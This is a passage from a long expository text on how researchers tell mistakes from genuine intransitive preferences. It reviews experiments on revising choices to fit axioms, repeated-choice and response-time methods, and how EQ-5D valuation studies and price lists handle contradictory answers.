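| Gamble | 32% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €15 | €15 | €2 | €0 |
| B | €20 | €6 | €6 | €0 |
| C | €10 | €10 | €10 | €0 |

Suppose someone always chooses the gamble that keeps the largest gain they could miss as small as possible. Between A and B, they could miss out on €9 by taking B, because B pays €6 in the second column and A pays €15. They could miss out on at most €5 by taking A, so they choose A. Between B and C, they could miss out on €10 by taking C but at most €4 by taking B, so they choose B. Between A and C, they could miss out on €8 by taking A but at most €5 by taking C, so they choose C. Like the kidney respondent, this person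 followed one rule throughout and ended up with a cycle. Using similar gambles, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found in 1991 that 21 of 100 people made choices that formed a cycle in this direction.

Herweg and colleagues first asked participants whether to let each of four axioms determine their choices. They called the axioms "choice assistants", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to follow anything called a rule. After choosing between gambles, all participants reviewed their decision about each axiom together with every choice it applied to, whether or not the two conflicted. The screen showed the choice the axiom implied but did not describe the participant's choices as inconsistent.

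Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the axiom and making choices consistent with it, and as intentional if the participant ended up declining the axiom and still violating it. Across all four axioms, 70 percent of the clear cases were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

The main experiment had 237 participants, of whom 68 percent initially selected transitivity and 28 percent violated it at least once. The published percentages imply that 30 people violated transitivity intentionally and 11 by mistake, so 73 percent of these 41 clear cases were intentional. Another 29 people fit neither category. Some of them still accepted transitivity at the end while making choices that violated it. Intentional violators were therefore fewer than half of the 70 people in these three groups.

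Regret may not explain why people cycled. In the main experiment, participants could see which prizes would come up together, and so what they might miss by making each choice. Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people as separate lists of prizes and probabilities, which hid this information. If regret caused the cycles, there should have been fewer of them. Instead, 45 percent of these participants violated transitivity, and 83 percent of the clear violations counted as intentional. Herweg and colleagues take this as a sign that their result is robust, but it also means that the experiment does not identify why people kept their cycles.

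### Why the transitivity results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study treats people who do nothing. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, if a participant changed nothing, the conflict counted as unresolved, not as a mistaken choice or a rejection of the axiom. In the Bonn experiment, a participant who declined transitivity at the start, violated it and then changed nothing counted as an intentional violator. Only people who changed at least one lottery choice could count as having made a mistake. Participants who changed nothing because they were tired would therefore have raised the share of intentional violations.

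Declining the choice assistant is also weak evidence that someone rejects transitivity. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a person who agrees with a rule may see no need to select it, because they expect their choices to follow it anyway. Others may want to choose for themselves.

Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their result. They point out that, across all four axioms, participants had changed their decision about the axiom in 29 percent of the intentional violations, compared with 3 percent of the mistakes. The cases where participants accepted an axiom and dropped it after seeing their choices are the most convincing examples of intentional violation. But in the other 71 percent of intentional violations, participants had declined the axiom from the beginning.

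A fairer comparison includes only people who initially selected transitivity, because they had to either drop the axiom or correct their choices to count in either category. In this group, 43 percent of the clear violations were intentional, which is not significantly different from half. Herweg and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that leaving out people who decline an axiom makes violations look more like mistakes. The comparison also shows that much of the 73 percent comes from people who never had to change anything.

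Even an even split is far from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result of 27 corrected choices to 2 rejections of transitivity. To find out whether the definitions explained the rest, Herweg and colleagues applied each study's method to the other's data in the 2024 version of their paper. They used the 112 people who had seen the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format and counted only those who had selected the axiom. The percentages for transitivity were:

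| | Changed lotteries to comply | Dropped transitivity | Left the conflict | Made other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck (41 violations) | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Herweg and colleagues (42 violations) | 0 | 31 | 64 | 5 |

The zero is hard to reconcile with the 2026 version, which classifies 17 percent of the clear transitivity violations in this format as mistakes. Both figures can be right only if everyone who made those mistakes first declined transitivity and later accepted it. Even if the true figure is somewhat above zero, the gap between the studies is still large.

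Herweg and colleagues also did the reverse exercise, assuming that everyone in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who had declined an axiom and violated it would have kept doing so. Even then, about two-thirds of the clear violations of the four axioms that both studies tested would count as mistakes. Changing the definition therefore doesn't reverse either study's result.

That leaves the lotteries and the way the experimenters presented the conflicts. The lotteries probably matter a great deal. Most people who violated transitivity in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had lost track or overlooked a better option. The Bonn gambles involved real trade-offs, and a person could find a reason for each choice in the cycle. Presentation may also matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dealt with one conflict at a time and read that their choices were inconsistent with the rule. The Bonn participants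 saw all the relevant choices at once, so someone who had made cyclic choices twice could take that as evidence against the axiom. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes.

The kind of options in the survey therefore matters when a researcher decides how to handle cycles. If one option is clearly better, or the questions form a price list, most people will probably accept a correction. If each comparison involves a different trade-off, as with the kidney patients, a substantial share may want to keep their answers, which an imputed order would override.

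### Conflicts that people left unresolved

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 37 percent of their violations unresolved, although they had selected the axiom and could see that their choices broke it. They still wanted choices made for them according to the axiom, at least in other cases, so these violations are not intentional in the sense of declining the axiom.

Nielsen and Rehbeck think effort is the most obvious reason participants left conflicts unresolved. Participants had already thought about the lotteries once, and some faced as many as 22 conflicts. The share of conflicts left unresolved was 31 percent at participants' first opportunity to revise violations of an axiom and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In the version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants selected more axioms and so faced more conflicts. There the share rose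 from 33 to 65 percent, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

Conflicts with the opposite rules also support this explanation. Participants left 33 percent of them unresolved, about the same share as for the axioms. People are unlikely to have a considered reason for keeping both a senseless rule and choices that break it, so many of these participants had probably stopped paying attention or did not understand the conflict. The same is likely true of some participants who left conflicts with the sensible axioms unresolved.

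People can also have a more principled reason to leave a conflict unresolved. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued in 2009 that someone can reasonably accept a rule in general and make an exception in a particular case. Nielsen and Rehbeck's payment scheme did not discourage this, because each decision had its own chance of counting toward payment and participants lost nothing by being inconsistent.

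Participants left 7 of the 41 transitivity violations unresolved, fewer than for most of the other axioms. The experiment offers an analyst little guidance on resolving these cases, because a respondent who accepts transitivity but keeps a cycle has not indicated which answer to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not offer placebo revisions because they expected these to tire participants further, so it is also unclear how many of the revised choices people would have changed without any conflict.

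### Who gives way to the axiom

In a follow-up online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only independence. They simplified the last stage by asking people directly whether they wanted to keep the rule, and whether they wanted to keep their original choices or switch to the rule's choices. They also gave participants ten questions that measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

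People who scored below average on a measure of how inclined they were to check their first thoughts changed their choices to fit the independence axiom after 36 percent of violations and dropped the axiom after 17 percent. Those who scored above average changed their choices after 27 percent of violations and dropped the axiom after 30 percent, but the difference between these two rates is not significant.

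People who changed their choices to follow the axiom also decided faster, making their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Fast decisions often indicate strong preferences, so these participants may have felt strongly that they should follow the axiom. They may also have deferred to a rule that seemed authoritative, or been unsure of their original choices and glad of help. One participant wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched all of them to follow the rule.

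Another result from the online experiment suggests that deference played a part. Participants changed their choices to comply after 31 percent of violations of independence and the same percentage of violations of its opposite. If they had been correcting mistakes because they understood the principle, they should have complied more often with independence, the sensible rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat revised choices as a better guide to what people want, because people make them with more information. The reflection scores are a reason to be cautious about that assumption. However, they show only a correlation, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did not test whether the correlation holds for transitivity. Transitivity is easier to understand than independence, so people who accept it may be more likely to know what they are agreeing to.

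## Telling error from real intransitivity with repeated choices and response times

Researchers can also look for mistakes without showing people an axiom or a contradiction. They ask the same questions many times and compare how often and how quickly a person gives each answer. If a cycle comes from the rule a person uses to choose, it should keep recurring, whereas random errors vary from one repetition to the next.

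A single cycle is weak evidence of real intransitivity. If errors are independent, a respondent with a transitive preference over three options who gets each pair wrong with probability *e* gives a cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*), which is 16 percent when *e* is 20 percent.

A respondent who has a cyclic preference and errs at the same rate gives a cycle 52 percent of the time. If one respondent in 20 has such a preference, someone who gives a cycle has only a 15 percent chance of having one, because most cycles come from errors by the other 19. That chance rises to 44 percent if the person gives the same cycle a second time, and to 77 percent if they give it a third time.

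### Tversky's gambles

Tversky, whose interviews with students about their cycles came after the experiment, had them choose between these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a 25-cent difference in the prize was easy to see but a 1/24 difference in the chance of winning was not. Tversky expected students who used his threshold rule to choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, where the chances of winning are close, but e over a, where they are far apart.

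Eight students who had shown signs of using the rule came back once a week for five weeks and judged every pair 20 times. Tversky took a student to prefer whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. He tested *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, all in the direction the rule predicts. Five of the six violations were statistically significant.

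One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. Any fixed order contradicts at least one of these five majorities. With an error rate of 20 percent, errors would produce even the weakest of them, 15 choices out of 20, less than once in a million times.

Tversky also varied the gambles in a single session with 36 other students. Thirteen showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability. This is what should happen if the pattern comes from ignoring small differences.

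### Transitive preferences that change

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true orders. Another objection is that a person's order may change between occasions.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) show how transitive preferences can produce majority choices that form a cycle. Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week, each day after teaching in a different building. When offered two places to meet, she always picks the one closer to where she has just taught, so her preferences are transitive on any given day. Across the three days, however, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee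 shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore replace Tversky's test with a mixture model. It assumes that a person holds some transitive order at every moment, and that the chance of choosing x over y is the total probability of the orders that put x above y. The model still rules out some patterns. Anyone who ranks x above y and y above z at a given moment must also rank x above z, so the choice probabilities have to satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

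*P*(x over y) + *P*(y over z) − *P*(x over z) ≤ 1.

Under the model, someone who chooses x over y 90 percent of the time, and y over z just as often, must choose x over z at least 80 percent of the time. Tversky's student chose a over d 45 percent of the time and d over e 85 percent, so the student should have chosen a over e at least 30 percent of the time but did so only 15 percent of the time. On its own, a shortfall of three choices in 20 is within ordinary sampling error.

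Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies, some of which used options designed to produce cycles. They found about as many violations of the triangle inequality as a test at the 5 percent level would produce by chance. They also criticise counting cycles. With 102 options, reversing a single answer can create one cycle or 100, depending on how far apart the two options are in the person's ranking. A survey team that re-interviews the people with the most cycles may therefore be picking those who made one mistake between two widely separated options.

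But a respondent can pass this test with intransitive preferences or fail it with transitive ones. Someone with a fixed cyclic preference who errs one time in three passes, because they produce the same three two-thirds majorities as the professor. In an example inspired by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, someone always ranks x first, y second and z third, but errs 5 percent of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25 percent of the time on x and z. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which breaks the inequality.

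Birnbaum's "true and error" model lets preferences change between sessions but not within one. If a person answers the same question differently within a session, at least one answer must be an error, so researchers can estimate a separate error rate for each pair of options. Butler and Pogrebna reported evidence of intransitive preferences in 2018. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with his model and argued that changing preferences and errors could together explain that evidence.

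Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, found that British household spending contradicts the standard mixture model, in which preferences vary across the population but are all transitive. Because the analysis concerns a population of consumers, a researcher cannot use it to identify which respondent has a cyclic preference.

### Adding response times

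Researchers could not tell error from real intransitivity using choice frequencies alone, because someone could usually propose another pattern of errors that fitted the data. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses the time each choice takes. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people choose faster and make fewer errors when one option is clearly better. If errors caused most cycles, at least some choices in each cycle should be slow.

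The method compares how many times the person has chosen each option by every possible deadline. Suppose two respondents each face A and C 20 times and each choose C 12 times:

| Choices made within | Respondent quick to choose C | Respondent quick to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | C 5, A 2 | C 2, A 5 |
| 2 seconds | C 10, A 5 | C 8, A 7 |
| Any time | C 12, A 8 | C 12, A 8 |

If C is ahead or level at every deadline, and ahead at some, the analyst concludes that the person prefers C. This holds for the respondent who is quick to choose C. The other respondent chose C just as often, but A is ahead among the fastest choices, so the analyst draws no conclusion. In symbols, the data identify a preference for x over y if, for every time *t*,

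*p*(x, y) *F*(x, y)(*t*) ≥ *p*(y, x) *F*(y, x)(*t*),

with a strict inequality for some *t*. Here *p*(x, y) is the share of choices that went to x, and *F*(x, y)(*t*) is the share of those choices made by time *t*.

To see why this works, let *V* be how strongly the person favours x over y at the moment of choosing. It equals a stable strength of preference plus an error that averages zero. The person chooses x when *V* is positive and y when it is negative, and chooses faster the further *V* is from zero. Choices of x made before a deadline are then those where *V* is above some level *s*, and choices of y made before it are those where *V* is below −*s*. If x keeps up with y at every deadline, *P*(*V* > *s*) is at least *P*(*V* < −*s*) for every *s*. The average of *V* is the sum of these differences over all values of *s*,

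∫ [*P*(*V* > *s*) − *P*(*V* < −*s*)] d*s*,

so it cannot be negative. Since the errors average zero, the average of *V* is the stable preference.

The argument holds whatever the shape of the errors, which may be lopsided and may differ between pairs. *Time will tell* (2018), by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, proved the result for people with transitive preferences. The newer version gives each pair its own strength of preference, so the strengths can form a cycle. If errors average zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices, no model with a transitive preference can fit the data when the condition holds for every pair in a cycle.

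### How many cycles pass the test

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments in which people chose between gambles with a single prize. Davis-Stober, one of the three authors of the mixture reanalysis, ran one of them with two other researchers and published it in 2015. Its 60 participants judged 20 pairs 48 times each, over four sessions. In the other, published by Kalenscher and colleagues in 2010, 30 people in a brain scanner judged ten pairs 20 times each. The figures below are averages across participants:

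| | 2015 experiment | 2010 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for which the method identifies a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles where it does so for every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those where the preferences are cyclic | 19% | 14% |
| Possible cycles where the majorities are cyclic | 21% | 15% |
| Share of those that the method confirms | 19% | 40% |

Where the method identifies every preference, the share of cyclic majorities falls only from 21 to 19 percent in one experiment and from 15 to 14 percent in the other, and neither difference is significant. If most cycles came from errors, the drop should be much larger. The confirmed cycles are a minimum count of the real ones, because the unconfirmed ones may be real too. The full method confirms far fewer cycles than a cruder check based only on whether every choice in a cycle was faster than the person's median, which would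 have attributed 54 and 90 percent of the majority cycles to something other than error.

In the 2010 experiment, the share of fully identified cycles that were intransitive also varied widely across participants, from zero to one half. In most trials, one participant chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425, and the $425 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450, but the $450 gamble over the $400 one. The majorities were 65, 90 and 60 percent, and all three passed the test. Another participant had a cycle with similar majorities of 55, 80 and 60 percent, but one pair failed the test.

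In many of the confirmed cycles, people accept a series of small trades but would reject the large trade they add up to. The participant with the confirmed cycle took better odds when the gambles were close and the bigger prize when they were far apart, the reverse of what Tversky's students did. Someone who ignores small differences in prizes rather than in probability would choose this way.

The proof concerns a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but an experiment only estimates them. If someone is indifferent between two gambles and chooses at random 20 times, one gamble will be ahead or level at every deadline by luck in about 35 percent of cases. With three such pairs, the person would appear to have a real cycle about 1 percent of the time. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that about 4 percent of possible cycles passed the test in the 2015 experiment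 and 7.5 percent in the 2010 one, so such luck probably does not explain the overall result. But any one person's cycle is still less certain than the proof suggests.

Fast choices can also come from habits unrelated to what a person wants. If a respondent hurries through a survey by clicking on the left-hand patient, the method will count those quick choices as preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues answer that inattention usually slows people down, which is true of distraction but less obviously true of haste. The method can therefore show that a cycle has a systematic cause without showing that the person endorses it.

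### People who vary their answers on purpose

People may also change their answers deliberately. In an experiment that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported in 2017, participants answered some questions several times in a row and knew that the questions would repeat. A large majority still changed their answers to at least some of them, even though they could not have forgotten their last answer.

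A respondent choosing which of two equally deserving patients, A or C, should get a kidney might vary their answers to give each a chance. If they pick A six times out of ten, an error model treats the four choices of C as mistakes. Response times may not help, because if the respondent takes equally long over both answers, A will have been chosen more often than C by any given time, and an analyst using response times will infer a preference for A. A survey can avoid this by letting respondents choose a coin toss, which distinguishes those who want to give both patients a chance from those who can't decide.

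### Scoring people for consistency

Repeating every question is expensive, so a researcher might prefer to score each person's consistency and review only the worst scorers. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested whether such scores are stable enough for this, using eight data sets with more than 1,600 participants. In their own experiments, people divided money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. One score measured how much money a person's inconsistencies wasted, and the other, from Houtman and Maks, counted the choices that were consistent with one another.

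Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. Nitsch and his co-authors call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate. When they compared scores from two sittings, or from two halves of one sitting, reliability ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. When 148 people did the same task in three visual formats, agreement between formats was only 0.28 to 0.41. Using a person's first score to predict the second produced about twice as much error as assuming that everyone scores the average.

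The likely reason is that most people were fairly consistent, which left few differences to measure. In a follow-up with 97 of the participants, Nitsch and colleagues let people revise ten randomly selected choices in each block. Average consistency fell slightly, and reliability did not improve. The screen reminded people what they had chosen but did not point out contradictions. Such reminders made revisions less likely in Breig and Feldman's pilot. The result is therefore weak evidence about the kind of revision Benjamin and colleagues studied, but it does suggest that researchers should look for specific contradictions instead of labelling some respondents as irrational.

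### Three tests that flag different choices

A researcher could also look for signs that a particular choice went wrong. Bernheim and colleagues compared three such tests on the same kinds of decisions. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble on $30. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's average payout in half of the questions and a dollar below it in the rest. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure amount half the time, but participants took it about three-quarters of the time. The tests disagreed about whether this caution was a mistake:

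- **Misconceptions.** Participants filled in a table of the prizes and probabilities. Those who did so correctly took the sure amount 75 percent of the time, and those who made errors took it 67 percent of the time. By this test, misunderstanding does not explain the caution.
- **Confidence.** Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They took the sure amount in 43 percent of choices rated below 50 and in 78 percent of the others. By this test, the *lack* of caution is the mistake.
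- **Matching patterns.** Participants also faced problems with the same arithmetic but no risk, where one option simply paid more. They still favoured the option that looked safe, choosing it 64 percent of the time. By this test, the caution is a mistake, because people show the same pattern where it is plainly wrong.

Follow-up experiments explained much of the disagreement. For half of the risky choices they explained, participants said their confidence was limited mainly because the option they had chosen was risky. The matching pattern arose largely because people mistook the risk-free problems for gambles. When both kinds of problem had the same display and a reminder said that no risk was involved, participants chose the "safe" option 53 percent of the time, close to the correct 50 percent.

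The check for misconceptions was the most trustworthy of the three, but it missed about a quarter of the objective errors in the risk-free problems. It was also little help with contradictions. In 6 percent of 1,614 cases, someone chose the gamble over the higher sure amount but the lower sure amount over the gamble, a cycle like those on Nielsen and Rehbeck's price list. Most people who contradicted themselves this way had described both options correctly. Participants had made an error in at least one of the two tables in 25 percent of these cases, compared with 17 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

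### Which answers to repair and which to send back

No single test shows which answers are mistakes, but the pattern across repeated answers can narrow down the choice of remedy:

| What the researcher finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Answers vary, but the majorities form an order | Fit a model with response error, after checking for biases such as a preference for the left side |
| The majorities form a cycle, but some are narrow or the choices are slow | Collect more answers, or leave the pairs unranked |
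| The same cycle recurs with clear majorities and fast choices | Show the respondent the cycle and ask whether they endorse the rule behind it |
| Answers change with the day or the circumstances | Ask which circumstances should count |
| The respondent misread a fact | Correct the fact and ask that question again |

Imputing an ordering is easiest to defend when a respondent's errors scatter around a stable order, which is also when algorithms that find the nearest ordering can recover it. It is hardest to defend when the same cycle keeps recurring, because more data will then only confirm that the imputed order contradicts what the person regularly chooses. Low confidence or a poor consistency score may be a reason to ask the respondent again, but neither justifies changing an answer for them.

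Few surveys can collect this much data about every pair. Asking about all 28 pairs of the eight kidney patient profiles 20 times would take 560 questions, while repeating only the three pairs in a cycle would take 60. Mixing in irrelevant gambles, as Tversky did, makes it harder for people to repeat answers from memory. The researcher should judge the cycle by the new answers alone. The original three answers were singled out because they formed a cycle, so including them would make an accidental cycle look more like real intransitivity.

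## Practice in surveys and decision analysis

Surveys that inform real decisions can rarely repeat a question 20 times, so the people who run them deal with contradictions in ways that need fewer questions. Health economists have a lot of practice at this, because many countries value treatments with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients use it to rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, so it describes 3,125 health states.

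A *value set* assigns each health state a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Researchers estimate it from interviews with the public. NICE, the agency that judges whether treatments offer the English health service value for money, combines these numbers with length of life to get quality-adjusted life years, then calculates the cost of each extra one. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), replacing the old UK value set with a new one lowered that cost by a median of 12 percent for the cancer medicines in a sample of 39 past decisions. For medicines that relieve other conditions without extending life, the cost rose by a median of 59 percent. The two value sets come from different questionnaires and different decades, so these figures show the effect of changing the whole value set and can't isolate the effect of how contradictory answers were treated.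 NICE confirmed the switch on 27 August 2026, as Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

### Showing people the ranking behind their answers

Most recent value sets follow an interview protocol from the EuroQol Group, which developed the questionnaire. Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work*. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years in some health state and a shorter life in full health, and varies the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at six years, the state gets a value of 0.6. For states the respondent considers worse than being dead, a modified version of the question allows values down to −1. Each respondent values ten states, and a statistical model estimates values for the rest.

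Because every state gets a number, the ranking of states can't contain a cycle. But the numbers can conflict with a ranking that nobody would dispute. Suppose state A is moderate pain and state B is the same pain plus being unable to walk. If a respondent says that A is as good as six healthy years and B is as good as seven, the answers rank B above A, though the respondent surely prefers A. In the first wave of studies, about 20 percent of respondents gave some state a lower value than the worst state the questionnaire can describe.

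Since version 2.0 of the protocol, respondents who have finished valuing their ten states see them listed from best to worst in the order their answers imply. They can click on any state that seems to be in the wrong place. The interviewer doesn't ask for a new value, so this is only partial self-revision. Researchers leave the flagged answers out when they estimate the value set.

The screen does not point out contradictions. For *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024) also told interviewers not to comment on answers that seemed illogical. Withholding such comments reduces the risk of demand effects, although asking respondents to look for misplaced states may itself suggest that there are some.

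### What flagging does to the data

Stolk and colleagues report that about one respondent in three reconsiders at least one answer. Wong, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module on the Improvement of Time Trade-Off Data*, measured the effect on contradictions in the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Further figures come from a full value set for Hong Kong by Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module to Model EQ-5D-5L Health States*, and from *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan* (2024), which used the older three-level version of the questionnaire. The table gives the share of respondents or interviews with at least one contradiction. The two Hong Kong samples may overlap.

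| Sample | Before removing flagged answers | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 404 people | 17.8% | 10.6% | 40% |
| Hong Kong trial, 403 people | 31.8% | 22.3% | 30% |
| Hong Kong value set, 1,014 people | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Jordan, 301 people | 9% | 7% | 22% |

In all four samples, most people who had contradicted themselves still did so afterwards. Swedish respondents flagged answers more often, marking 11 percent of all answers in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (2022), compared with 5 percent for the Hong Kong value set and 3 percent in Jordan. The share of Swedish respondents with a single contradiction fell from 17 to 7 percent.

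The published text on the Hong Kong value set makes flagging look more effective than it was. It reports that 285 of the 340 people who flagged something (84 percent) removed their contradictions, but 193 of those 285 had no contradictions to begin with. Of the 147 people who had a contradiction and flagged something, 92 (63 percent) ended up with none. Another 140 people had a contradiction and flagged nothing.

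The 193 people also provide a rough equivalent of Benjamin and colleagues' placebo revisions. Among respondents without a contradiction, 27 percent flagged at least one answer, compared with 51 percent of those with a contradiction. Some of the 27 percent will have had good reason. Someone who thinks severe depression is worse than severe pain, but valued them the other way round, has put them in the wrong order even though neither state is worse in every respect. Others may have flagged an answer because the interviewer invited them to look for mistakes. The percentages don't show how large each group is.

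Removing the flagged answers had little effect on the value set. The value of the worst state was −0.803 with all the answers and −0.864 without the flagged ones. Under the second estimate, a treatment that restored someone from that state to full health for a year would gain about 3 percent more. The values of mild states hardly changed. Part of the drop may have occurred because people flagged 3.2 percent of the answers at the bottom of the scale but 5.5 percent of all the others, so removing flagged answers gave the lowest ones slightly more weight.

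A more worrying
 problem is that flagging filters some groups' answers more heavily than others'. In Hong Kong, 41 percent of people with a degree or other post-secondary education flagged an answer, compared with 25 percent of those with primary schooling or less. People who had been seriously ill themselves flagged less often than the rest (25 percent against 37 percent). Wong and colleagues suggest that people with greater cognitive skills may be more likely to use the screen, although education was their only indicator of those skills.

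A longer procedure can change far more answers. According to *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals' Health State Valuations*, 74 percent of participants changed their valuations after discussing them in a group, and the changes affected the average values. This suggests that people who only briefly review their own ranking keep many answers they would change after a discussion. But these participants used a different valuation method and heard other people's arguments, so the figure doesn't mean that most EuroQol respondents have made mistakes they haven't noticed.

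### When the interviewer causes the contradictions

Interviewers cause some contradictions. In the first EuroQol studies, certain interviewers systematically left out the explanation of states worse than being dead, and their respondents never rated any state as worse than being dead. Other interviewers rushed. The protocol therefore now includes a check on each interviewer. Software marks an interview as suspect if, for example, the respondent completes all ten valuations in under five minutes or values some state at least 0.5 below the worst state. An interviewer with four or more suspect interviews in the first ten gets more training. If the next ten are no better, the study team can dismiss the interviewer and discard all their data.

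Ramos-Goñi (2016) compared studies in the same countries with and without these checks. Breaches of the protocol fell from 87 to 5 percent in Spain and from 20 to 8 percent in the Netherlands. *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* (2025) reports a similar improvement in another valuation task. In the pilot, 14 of 20 people gave illogical ratings, for instance by rating "moderate" problems as milder than "slight" ones. The team changed the wording and retrained the interviewers, and the rate dropped considerably. Almost all the remaining illogical answers came from one interviewer, whom the team removed.

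Asking those 14 people to revise their answers, or having an algorithm correct them, would have treated one badly worded question as 14 separate mistakes. Neither method can fix problems that run through a whole study. England's first value set for the five-level questionnaire used the original protocol, and NICE declined to recommend it after an independent review raised concerns about the data and the modelling. In his advice on that value set, Manski considered it premature to have used that version of the protocol for anything except a pilot.

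### Deleting respondents

Analysts often handle contradictory answers by excluding the respondents who gave them. *In search of a 'pan-European value set'; application for EQ-5D-3L* notes that Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded anyone who valued a better state more than 0.5 below a worse one. Recent studies still exclude respondents for similar reasons. In *A time trade-off study to determine health-state utilities of transplant recipients* (2024), 738 of 1,020 respondents passed the quality rules, which excluded people who valued the mildest state below more severe ones, answered very fast, or gave every state the same value. *Burden and disutility of sleep disturbance and early morning OFF symptoms* (2026), on Parkinson's disease, replaced people who put the extreme states in an illogical order with new participants. Because replacement keeps the sample at its planned size, these exclusions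 are easy to overlook.

The best-known case against deletion concerns discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ on several features, such as two clinics with different waiting times and prices. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, write that researchers commonly delete answers from people who fail a test of non-satiation, usually by choosing an option that is worse on every feature, or from people with lexicographic preferences, who decide by a single feature.

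Lancsar and Louviere claim only that some of these answers are rational, and that deleting those removes valid preferences, skews the sample and reduces the model's statistical power. Someone might pick the clinic that looks worse as described because they take its low price as a sign of something the description left out. Someone who always decides by waiting time may care about it more than any other feature. An analyst who deletes that person's answers will then underestimate how much the public minds waiting.

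They also argue that random utility theory may be able to accommodate these answers. Models based on it, such as the Bradley-Terry model, predict that people will occasionally choose the worse option. Suppose everyone in a survey picks the better option 95 percent of the time. An analyst who deletes everyone who fails any test question will remove 5 percent of the sample with one question and 14 percent with three, even though the people removed are no different from those who stay.

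Listening to respondents explain their reasoning can show whether an odd answer makes sense. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked people to think aloud during a choice experiment and found that the usual tests labelled some of them irrational when their spoken reasoning was sensible. Recording and coding speech is too slow for a large survey, but a small study can show whether a test catches inattention or something else before analysts use it to delete data.

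Researchers have no agreed rule for handling respondents who contradict themselves, and the choice can change the findings. *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* (2024) kept all its respondents, a third of whom had contradicted themselves, because there was no general rule and some groups may be more prone to contradiction than others. Some effects were statistically significant only in the analysis that excluded these respondents. That could mean that inconsistent answers had hidden real effects, or that the remaining respondents differed from those excluded. Publishing both analyses, as this study did, at least lets readers see how much the results depend on the choice.

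### Prompting people on price lists

Economists face the same decision with price lists like Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Suppose a list compares an even chance of $10 or nothing with sure amounts from $1 to $10. A respondent prefers the gamble to $1, $2 and $3, takes the sure $4, goes back to the gamble at $5, and takes the sure amount from $6 upwards. This respondent has switched three times, while a consistent person would switch only once, at the amount the gamble is worth to them.

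| Remedy | What the gamble seems to be worth |
|---|---|
| Reverse the answer at $4 | Between $5 and $6 |
| Reverse the answer at $5 | Between $3 and $4 |
| Count the sure amounts chosen (six of ten) and assume they were the six largest | Between $4 and $5 |
| Drop the respondent | No estimate |
| Ask the respondent to look again | Whatever they decide |

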